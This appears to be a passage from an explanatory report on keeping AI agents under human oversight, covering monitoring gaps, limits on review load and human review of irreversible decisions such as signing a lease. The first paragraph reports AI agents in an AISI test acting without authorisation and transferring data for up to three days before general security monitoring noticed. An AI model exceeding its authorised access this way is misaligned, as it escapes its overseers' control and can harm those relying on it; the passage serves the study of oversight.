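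The power to stop an AI system depends on someone noticing the problem in time. AISI contained its July incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents' unauthorised behaviour had begun up to three days earlier. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, so it relied on general security monitoring, which picked up unusual data transfers. It is now adding live monitoring of tests and tighter controls on internet access. Although the maintainer kept the code out of the project, it was the security monitoring that revealed the wider problem.

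A third option is to limit how much work reaches reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* proposes estimating each submission's review load from features a computer can count, such as length and number of citations, then capping the total load admitted. In simulations with assumed values, this delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding review capacity alone. That advantage disappeared in most simulations if the cap's effect on the load faded within about six years.

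Better review tools also delay overload, but the length of the delay depends on how fast the work grows. By the same paper's calculation, a permanent 95% cut in review work delays overload by 11.4 years if the load grows by 30% a year and capacity stays fixed. If the load instead doubled every four months, as METR's time horizons originally did, the same cut would delay overload by about 17 months.

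The disagreement is narrower for reversible mistakes. If an agent misfiles the retailer's invoices, the firm can discover this by checking a sample and correct them the following week. If an agent can sign the lease, monitoring may reveal a mistake only after the lease binds the retailer, so a person needs to review that decision beforehand and have enough time to do so.
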